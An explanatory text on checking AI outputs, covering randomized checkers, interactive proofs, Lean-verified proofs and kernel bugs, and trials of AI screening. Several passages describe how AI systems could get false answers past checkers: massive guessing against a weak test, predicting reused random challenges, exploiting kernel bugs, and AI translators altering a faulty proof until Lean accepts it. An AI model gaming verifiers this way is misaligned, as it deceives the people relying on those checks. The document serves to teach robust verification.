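Some answers need no extra data because a checker can verify them with a randomized test. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found such a test for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). A system gives their product as a matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), but the last entry should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50.

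With matrices this small, anyone can redo the multiplication. For two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the usual method takes a billion multiplications. Freivalds's checker instead picks a random list r of 0s and 1s, called a vector. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. That takes at most three million multiplications. If C is the true product, the two results always agree. For the small example, there are only four possible vectors:

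| r | A(Br) | Cr | Does it expose the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

Two of the four vectors expose the mistake. For any false product, at least half of the possible vectors of 0s and 1s do. Given a wrong entry, we can pair up the vectors that differ only in the position matching its column. Switching that position from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results by the size of the error, so the gap can't be zero for both vectors, and at least one vector in each pair exposes the mistake.

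So one test accepts a false product at most half the time. Twenty independent tests all accept it with a probability of at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, and take roughly 6% of the work of multiplying the large matrices again. These bounds hold for every false product, whereas casting out nines always accepts certain false products.

### When a system keeps trying

A particular false product has a one in a million chance of passing. The chance that an accepted product is false may be much higher, because it also depends on how often the system submits false products. If a system submitted only false products, every product that passed would be false.

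This matters because many AI systems work by guessing and checking. Suppose a system submits a million false products and each passes with a probability of 1 in 2²⁰. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 1/1,048,576)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.61

or about 61%. A checker that is good enough for a single answer can therefore be nearly useless against a long search. Training creates the same danger, since reinforcement learning rewards whatever the checker accepts.

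Fixing this takes little extra work. With forty tests instead of twenty, a false product passes at most about once in a trillion times, and the chance that any of the million gets through falls below one in a million. This doubles the checker's work, but the system would need about a million times as many attempts to have the same chance as before of getting a false product through. People can only choose the right number of tests if they know roughly how many attempts the system has made, so they should ask for that number along with the answer.

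Repeating a test doesn't help if the checker has a bug. The faulty LEDA checker would have accepted the same bad schedule every time.

The calculation also assumes that the system can't predict the random vectors. If it could predict that the checker would use only (1, 1), it could change the bottom row of the true product from (43, 50) to (44, 49), and the false product would pass because both rows add up to 93. With 1,000 columns, even twenty known vectors would miss many possible errors. The checker should therefore choose its vectors after the system has submitted its answer, and choose new ones for every attempt. If it reused vectors, a system with access to the results of earlier attempts could gradually learn which errors they miss.

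### Questioning a prover

A checker can do more if it can ask questions. In an *interactive proof*, a weak but trustworthy *verifier* sends random challenges to a powerful but untrusted *prover*, which tries to convince it of a claim. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. Hammond and Adam-Day explain in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) that, under reasonable assumptions, the exchange lets the verifier settle many more kinds of problem than it could alone, with only a small chance of being misled.

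For example, a prover may claim that two graphs are different, and not just the same graph with its points renamed. Nobody knows a short certificate for this that works in general. But the verifier can secretly flip a coin to choose one of the graphs, shuffle the names of its points and ask the prover which graph it started from. If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no clue, so the prover can only guess, and it would guess right twenty times in a row only about once in a million attempts. The coin flip must stay secret, because a prover that saw it could answer correctly even if the graphs were the same.

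Many interactive proofs rely on the *sum-check protocol*, which checks the total of a very long sum. As a small example, let p(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3. The prover claims that the values of p add up to 16 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. (The values are 3, 3, 4 and 6.) All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101, but no number below is large enough for this to matter.

1. The prover adds up over y only, and sends the formula 4x + 6. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and checks that 6 + 10 = 16.
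2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and puts it in for x, which gives 26. The prover must now show that p(5, 0) + p(5, 1) = 26.
3. The prover sends the formula 10y + 8. The verifier checks that 8 + 18 = 26.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 6, and puts it in for y, which gives 68. It then calculates p(5, 6) = 60 + 5 + 3 = 68 for itself. The numbers match, so it accepts.

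Suppose the prover falsely claims a total of 17. The true formula, 4x + 6, would fail the first check, so the prover sends 5x + 6, which passes because 6 + 11 = 17. But at x = 5 this gives 31 instead of 26, so the prover has to defend another false claim. It sends 15y + 8, which passes because 8 + 23 = 31. At y = 6 this gives 98, but the verifier's own calculation gives 68, so the verifier rejects the claim. The false formulas agree with the true ones only at 0, so the prover would have succeeded only if the verifier had picked 0 in one of the rounds, which had about a 2% chance of happening.

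In *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024) used a computer to check the proof that a false claim passes with a probability of at most n × d / F. In this formula, n is the number of variables, d is the degree of the polynomial and F is the number of values available for each challenge. Here the limit is 2 × 2 / 101, or about 4%. Using remainders after division by the prime 2,147,483,647 would bring it below two in a billion.

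The protocol is unnecessary for a sum of four terms. But with 50 variables, the sum would have over a quadrillion terms. The prover would do most of the computation, and the verifier would only need to complete 50 rounds and evaluate p once.

Mistakes in implementing such proofs can undo their guarantees. Many deployed systems have no live verifier and instead compute each challenge by scrambling the prover's earlier messages, so that the prover can't know it in advance. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues cite a published description that left some values out of this calculation and so made several real systems vulnerable. In another case, which affected the cryptocurrency Zcash, a proof system was insecure because its public setup data included extra information.

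### Models that prove their own answers

Neural networks can learn to supply certificates. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, with 6.3 million weights, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the certificate is the pair of numbers −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides this sum, so no common divisor is larger than 6. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the sum equals 6, so it never accepts a false answer.

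An ordinary version of the model gave the right divisor 99.8% of the time but supplied no proof. When Amit and colleagues trained the model on examples of accepted proofs, it proved 60.3% of its answers. Further training, which rewarded the model whenever the checker accepted a proof, raised this to 78.3%. Including intermediate steps of the calculation in the training examples worked best. That model gave the right divisor 98.6% of the time and proved 96.0% of its answers.

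At those rates, the ordinary model gets 998 of 1,000 answers right, but the user can't tell which two are wrong. The best self-proving model gets only 986 right, but the user knows that 960 of them are correct and can set aside the other 40 answers, of which 26 are right and 14 wrong. The ordinary model's 99.8% accuracy applies to pairs of numbers like those in the test, and might be much lower on unusual pairs. The self-proving model might prove fewer of its answers on such pairs, but any proof that the checker accepted would still be valid.

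This was an easy case because people have known for centuries how to find these certificates. Amit and colleagues also had to train the model for this one problem, with a checker people had designed for it.

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested ten general-purpose language models on a wider range of problems, with 100 test cases built from 15 families. The models worked as *agents*, meaning that they could write and run programs and use other tools. Each agent acted as the prover, and an ordinary program acted as the verifier. In the first two groups of tasks, the agent never saw the verifier's random choices, and the verifier would accept a false claim at most about once in eight million times. The table gives the average number of cases that two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and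 GPT-5.6 Terra, completed over three runs.

| Task | Cases | Sol | Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply a single certificate | 36 | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| Answer several rounds of challenges | 40 | 21.0 | 9.3 |
| Satisfy an existing proof tool, such as Lean | 24 | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| All tasks | 100 | 62.0 | 41.3 |

The agents often failed for practical reasons. In one run of the 40 cases with several rounds, Sol failed 16 and made mistakes in following the protocol or managing its tools and time in 7 of those. Terra made such mistakes in 18 of its 31 failures. Simple advice, such as to record the verifier's messages and leave time for the final submission, raised Terra's passes from 9 to 14, and an expert's strategy for each case raised them to 22. Tools mattered even more. On 18 of the single-certificate cases, Sol passed 12 with tools and 2 without.

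These scores don't show how often models can certify answers in ordinary use. Shu and colleagues kept a case only if Sol could complete it with the help of a reference solution and at least one weaker model failed. They also used only true claims, so the study measured how well agents can prove a claim, not whether they can trick the verifier into accepting a false one.

### Where certificates run out

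Some certificates are too large for anyone to read. The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples is an extreme case. A list of colors, which takes less than a kilobyte, is enough to show that the numbers up to 7,824 can be colored red and blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one color. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek needed a proof about 200 billion times as large to show that no such coloring exists for the numbers up to 7,825. A computer that read a gigabyte every second would take over two days to read it.

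When the host with the feuding guests has two rooms, every impossible guest list contains an odd ring, which serves as a short certificate. With three rooms, nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for every impossible list, and most computer scientists suspect that none exists. An interactive proof would let the verifier avoid reading an enormous certificate, but the prover might have to do an infeasible amount of work. Applying the sum-check protocol directly to the Pythagorean problem, for example, would require the prover to compute a sum over all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colorings.

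McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, and Cook mentions certificates for solving equations and finding prime numbers as well as for optimization. For other problems, people have not yet found a certificate. In theory, any program can produce certificates of a limited kind, but the method requires a formal proof that the program is correct, and nobody has such a proof for a neural network that reads scans. Nothing a network could print next to a photograph of a mole would prove that the mole is harmless.

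A valid certificate can also prove the wrong thing. In *Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough*, Yang (2026) imagines an AI system that plans public services for several districts. Software has checked a proof that no permitted plan costs less than the system's. Residents of some districts object that they would wait far too long for service. The proof is valid, but nobody included waiting times in the requirements.

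Once people state the missing requirement, the same methods can show what it would cost. Suppose the workshop has promised a customer 1.5 units of the second product, and nobody told the system. The plan with a profit of 11 makes only 1 unit. With the requirement y ≥ 1.5 added, the best plan is x = 1.5 and y = 1.5, with a profit of 7.5. This plan also has a certificate. Three times the second limit is 3x + 9y ≤ 18, and subtracting 7y, which is at least 10.5, leaves 3x + 2y ≤ 7.5. Keeping the promise costs 3.5 in profit. Officials could work out the cost of a limit on waiting times in the same way, but they and the residents would still have to decide how long is too long to wait.

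## Machine-checked proofs: what acceptance by a computer establishes

Each certificate so far used a kind of evidence that somebody had worked out for one kind of problem, such as odd rings for feuding guests or multipliers for production plans. A *formal proof* is a much more general certificate. It spells out an argument in enough detail for a program to check every step against the rules of logic, and it can support any claim that people can state exactly and derive from accepted assumptions.

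### How a proof assistant works

People write and check formal proofs with software called a *proof assistant*. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), the most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft.

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user first writes a *formal statement*: for all whole numbers a and b, if a is even and b is even, then a + b is even. Lean defines n to be even if n = r + r for some number r. So the proof starts from a = r + r and b = s + s, and uses r + s as the number that makes a + b even. The last step is to show that (r + r) + (s + s) = (r + s) + (r + s), which follows from earlier theorems about reordering sums.

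Hardly anyone types out every step of a proof. Users give short commands that make Lean search for the steps, or they have an AI system write the whole proof. Neither method has to be reliable, because a comparatively small program called the *kernel* checks the result and rejects any step that breaks the rules of logic. The soundness of the system therefore depends on the kernel.

A proof has to start somewhere, so Lean also has *axioms*, which are statements it accepts without proof. Roughly, the three standard axioms are that two statements that imply each other count as the same statement, that we may pick a member from any collection that isn't empty, and that we may treat things as equal once we have decided to group them together. Mathematicians do all of this routinely. A user can add more axioms, or write "sorry" to skip a step for now, but a simple command lists every axiom a theorem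 depends on and shows whether a "sorry" remains.

Accepting a Lean proof means accepting Lean's logical foundations. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) compares them with ordinary set theory plus infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sets so large that the usual axioms cannot prove they exist. The two systems prove the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. If this extended set theory contained a contradiction, Lean's logic would too, but nobody has found one.

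Authors rarely begin from the axioms, because they can cite Mathlib, a library with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Writing formal proofs still used to be very slow. Hales estimates that the 500,000 lines for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 person-years. AI systems have changed this through *autoformalisation*, the translation of ordinary mathematics into formal code. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines on the theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to verify a paper.

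Opaque AI systems often produce huge proof files that nobody has read. The Lean Language Reference tells users to be suspicious of such files. Its section *Validating a Lean Proof* defines "malicious" code as code written to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and includes every unreviewed AI-generated proof in that category.

### Four questions to ask

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its models, with Lean code for about 290 of the results. The following month Kevin Buzzard explained how to judge such code, in the Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His advice amounts to four questions.

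The first question is whether the formal statement matches the intended one. Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well formed. But it has no valid proof, so anyone who tries to prove it will eventually notice that something is wrong.

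A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof. Suppose an author remembers to make a, b and c positive, but writes "for some n of at least 3" instead of "for every n". This version is easy to prove. If a³ + b³ = c³, then a and b are both smaller than c, so a⁴ + b⁴ is smaller than c × (a³ + b³), which is c⁴. So for any a, b and c, the equation fails for n = 3 or n = 4. Lean would accept this proof, and someone who read only the theorem's name might think it solved, in one paragraph, a problem that took mathematicians over 350 years.

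In about 38 of OpenAI's 290 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers that impressive in itself, but the code does not check the proof of the conjecture.

The next check is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. This can be a practical problem. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat proof, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and Buzzard declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because unknown code could delete files.

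Even code that compiles may not prove the statement the reader has in mind. It might give a familiar symbol a new meaning, or add an axiom that makes the theorem trivial. To catch this with a tool called Comparator, somebody writes a short file that contains the statement and relies only on a trusted library such as Mathlib. Comparator then checks that the much longer proof file establishes the same statement and uses only permitted axioms, so people only have to read the short file.

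Finally, the proof might pass only because of a bug in the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's blue check marks next to a nonsensical proof. A bug outside the kernel caused this, and Lean's developers have since patched it. To guard against this, users can export the finished proof as plain data, which contains no program that could interfere with the check, and check it with several separately written kernels.

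### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

Eight days after Buzzard's post, mathematicians had to ask these questions about the most famous problem in their subject. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and extends it to complex numbers s for which the sum itself has no finite value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

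On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one would take nearly three years at two minutes a page and eight hours a day.

The statement, though, is only a couple of lines long. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could shape it to suit the proof. The statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The condition about 1 is there because the zeta function is undefined at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.)

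Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, started checking the same day. Most of the results below come from *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Two checks were still running when Sutherland posted the files, and the Lean community reported their outcomes the next day.

| Check | Problem it could have revealed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Errors or missing parts | No errors |
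| List the axioms | Hidden assumptions or skipped steps | Only the three standard axioms |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | Altered definitions | Identical |
| Compare the theorem with Mathlib's statement, using two tools | A theorem that only looks like the Riemann hypothesis | Same statement |
| Run other kernels on the proof | A bug in Lean's own kernel | Accepted |

Some of the checking was surprisingly fast. An independent kernel called nanoda took 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took just over three. A kernel called lean4lean reached its default step limit on five files, but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two kernels neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they could not handle one construction in it. These were failures of completeness, because the kernels could not process part of the proof but found no error in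 it.

On November 21 the maintainers of Lean and its library certified that the statement and the proof were both correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that by then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Four days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six kernels accepted this version and that its theorems match the original's word for word. It is a rewrite of the first proof, so it does not count as a second, independent one, but it is far easier to store, recheck and study.

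So the Riemann hypothesis is a theorem, and people knew this before they understood why it is true. Rubinstein has begun a guide for human readers, with help from three AI systems. The second draft has 265 pages and reduces the central inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Torres also reports that on the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a rival proof, which Alessandro Masullo had written in ordinary mathematical prose without AI. An expert had already spent months studying it. Within about eight hours, readers had used AI models to find problems in the draft and reported them to Vakil.

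Some mathematicians find this unsatisfying. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that this is basically an appeal to authority, and that people don't know a result is true until they have studied it and been convinced. Tymoczko made much the same complaint about Appel and Haken's use of a computer. The complaint applies to someone who simply takes the Lean community's word. But Sutherland's page lists the commands for repeating the check, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can run them, so nobody has to defer to a particular person or company. Friedman's argument is stronger when it comes to understanding, because someone could run all six kernels and still have no idea what the zeros of the zeta function have to do with the argument.

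### When the kernel is wrong

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a formal disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd, always leads to 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Lean's kernel and the proof checker nanoda both accepted Kumar's disproof, even though it was invalid.

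*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains what went wrong. Users can define new kinds of data in terms of existing ones, and for some of these new kinds the kernel builds auxiliary definitions. In certain cases, it dropped part of the user's definition while doing so and never checked that part. Someone could hide a meaningless expression there and use it to prove "False", a statement that should have no proof. Every other statement follows from "False", including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

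Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel dropped, but the version in question was a week old and had an unrelated bug that made it miss a wrong name in one type of expression. Kumar's proof had an expression of that type hidden in the part that Lean's kernel dropped. The nanoda bug was already public and had a fix. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Kiran Gopinathan traced the fault in Lean on July 28, and Lean's developers had a repair ready an hour later.

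Lawrence Paulson, who developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, responded sharply to the episode. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle starts from a few basic axioms and derives complicated kinds of definition from them outside the kernel. This is laborious, but a mistake in that work cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson also sees little use in storing whole proofs so that other programs can recheck them. He compares this to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel.

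De Moura's postmortem, published two days after Paulson's post, in effect answers it. Kumar's proof needed a different bug in each of two programs, so a second kernel is still worth having, provided people keep both up to date. An OpenAI researcher then used an AI system to search for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all the mistakes the system found. These were the kind of cases Paulson had lacked, although they came from a deliberate search and not from mathematicians' everyday work. His complaint about the kernel's size is harder to dismiss, because the July bug was in the sort of machinery he would keep out of it. Lean's developers have since started work on simpler kernels.

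If two kernels each accepted one false proof in a thousand, and their faults were independent, only about one false proof in a million would pass both. But kernels can have related faults. Lean4lean also had the July bug, because it handles these definitions the way the official kernel does. And an AI system that searches for a proof both kernels will accept may find a rare false proof that exploits faults in both.

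A better remedy is to prove that a kernel is sound. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes con-leche, a kernel written by Claude, and a proof that everything it accepts holds in a model built from set theory. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a proof of a false statement unless set theory is inconsistent. The argument is slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. That proof also covers only the program as written, so a bug in the compiler, which turns the program into instructions for the processor, could still let a false proof through. Lean's developers therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, with a different compiler, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. At least one of the two kernels would probably reject a false proof that relied on a compiler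 bug.

Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that there are now 36 checkers for Lean proofs. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to.

### A correct theorem next to a doubtful argument

A formal proof can be surprisingly little help in checking whether a written argument is right. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Under a suitable outside force, the speed of a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI published a long paper along with a Lean proof, but the Lean proof does not necessarily confirm the argument in the paper.

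Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that an AI system asked to translate a wrong proof into Lean can return a valid proof of the same theorem. They begin with a school-level theorem: x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave the chatbot ChatGPT a bad proof to write in Lean. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 but the product equals −1. ChatGPT replaced this with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof based on it.

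OpenAI's paper has subtler mismatches with the Lean code. One lemma bounds a function and its first m derivatives in terms of m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the code needs m + 5, so it is weaker and does not confirm the paper's lemma. The formal proof still works because the functions involved have derivatives of every order. For the fluid's pressure, the paper and the code prove different bounds by different methods.

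The mismatches arise because the AI system revises its translation until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, and no part of this loop checks the translation against the paper. If the paper contains a mistake, the system can get Lean to accept the translation only by departing from the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully. They say that resolving all the possible ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no program can solve in general. A program could still be a good translator, and their argument doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in these two passages, it described each mismatch in just over three minutes.

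Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Someone who only wants to use the final result can rely on the formal version. A mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma about m + 4 derivatives should have somebody check it. Torres points out that the Riemann hypothesis did not raise this difficulty at first, because there was no written proof to compare with the code.

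### Proofs about software

The same methods work for computer programs, where the theorem is a claim about what the program will do. Engineers usually look for crashes by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program enormous numbers of varied inputs. A proof can cover every possible input, but fuzzing can never try them all. There are 2¹²⁸ possible inputs of just 16 bytes, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need about 10²² years to finish.

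Anthropic and a company called Theorem had Claude write such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, some of which Claude first had to repair. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project, which produced 180 million lines of proof according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The theorems cover 239 test programs that use the libraries, each running as a single thread (doing one thing at a time), so they do not show that the libraries are free of bugs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the input must also be smaller than 64 megabytes, and the processor and operating system must behave like the mathematical models of a RISC-V chip and Linux that the proofs use. Under those conditions, each program will finish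 normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

The guarantee holds only under these conditions, so it does not cover a 70-megabyte file, a multithreaded program, or a part of the library that the test programs never use. It also does not apply to a laptop with an Intel processor, which runs different compiled code. And a program can finish normally with the wrong answer, so an image library that turned every photograph upside down could still satisfy the theorem.

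Verified programs sometimes fail outside the conditions their proofs cover. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes how, in April 2026, someone testing a program verified in Lean found that a specially made 156-byte ZIP file could make the program write past the end of its memory. The proof did not cover the source of the fault, which was Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program needed to run.

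### What people still have to read

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends that the verifier check the answer and a human check the question. The question fits in a couple of lines for the Riemann hypothesis, but a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib, because Mathlib does not yet contain the necessary definitions.

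The most extreme of Buzzard's examples is the classification of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem places every such group in one of several infinite families, except for 26 called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof in 2026. To know what it proves, a reader has to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, in a library written by AI. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct.

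A machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups would be some evidence that its definitions are right. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong in a way that left the real group off the list, the theorem would be false and would have no valid proof. But the proof would not reveal a definition so loose that it let in groups that don't belong. The theorem would still be true, but weaker than mathematicians thought.

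People can test a definition without reading all the code behind it by proving familiar facts about it in Lean. Mathlib contains a proof that its zeta function equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and another that the function is differentiable everywhere except at 1. A standard theorem shows that only one function has both properties, apart from its value at 1, which the formal Riemann hypothesis leaves out. Mathlib therefore has the right function, regardless of how the code constructs it. For the smallest sporadic group, a first test would be to prove that the definition gives a group with 7,920 elements. Someone who knows the sporadic groups well would have to choose the tests for the other 25.

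## Testing answers by experiment and trial

People have to test claims about the world, such as that a shadow on a scan is a tumor or that a protein folds into a certain shape, because no proof can show that they are true. To test a claim, people work out what else should happen if it is true, and then see whether it does.

Biologists tested an AlphaFold prediction about midnolin, a protein that helps cells break down other proteins. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for working out protein structures, had predicted that two parts of midnolin close around a short strand of the target protein. The biologists could test this without knowing how AlphaFold had arrived at it, because if the prediction was right, midnolin should not attach to a target that lacks the strand. *AlphaFold two years on*, by Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool (2024) of Google DeepMind, reports that when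 the biologists altered or removed the strand in several targets, midnolin no longer attached to them.

Tests like this are easy to get wrong. Suppose a chatbot recommends a herbal tea for colds, and nine of the ten people who drink it are well within two weeks. Most colds clear up by then anyway, so the figure means little without a comparison group that drinks something else. The testers also have to decide beforehand what would count as success, or they may notice afterwards that the tea seemed to help people over 50 and count that as a success. Somebody other than the chatbot has to judge who has recovered. Ten people are also too few, since they might all have had mild colds.

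### A trial with 106,000 women

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the usual kind, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). In the other, a neural network called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one read each of the others. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Because the groups were chosen at random, the researchers could compare their results without knowing how the network works.

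The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. These make a good test because the software has no part in finding them. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with usual screening.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That is 12% fewer, but the difference is between roughly 82 women and 93, which chance could easily produce. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AI-supported screening narrowly passed, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

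The result for cancers found at screening was clearer. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, about 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm, so the gain did not come from simply calling back more women.

Even so, the 80.5% needs careful reading. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives the number of cancers found at screening as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Adding the interval cancers gives the total for each group:

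- with AI, 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%
- without AI, 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74%

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 turned up later. This suggests that most of the additional cancers would not have been found within two years. Some would have become dangerous eventually, and finding them early may save lives, but others might never have caused any trouble, and treating those was unnecessary. The panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but only a much longer study could show whether fewer women die.

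The trial is a good reason to use this software, with this division of labor, in a screening program like the Swedish one. It did not test the software without radiologists or on women who had already found a lump, and it is not evidence that other products work. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran a Google system in the background at 12 British screening sites, they had to reset its threshold for suspicion because the cases differed from earlier ones.

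### Blind tests of AlphaFold

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and measuring one of these shapes in the laboratory can take months. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested methods for predicting these shapes. Every two years, laboratories supply proteins whose measured shapes are not yet public, and contestants submit their predictions, so they cannot look up the answers or adjust a prediction afterwards. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements.

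Before 2020, predictions of protein structure rarely scored above 90 out of 100, which is about as good as an experiment. That year AlphaFold2 scored above 90 for most of the proteins. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports that 110 research groups worked on 101 targets in the 2024 contest. Many groups used AlphaFold or systems built on it. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* found that, for single domains (parts of a protein that fold as a unit), the contestants got the overall fold of every target right.

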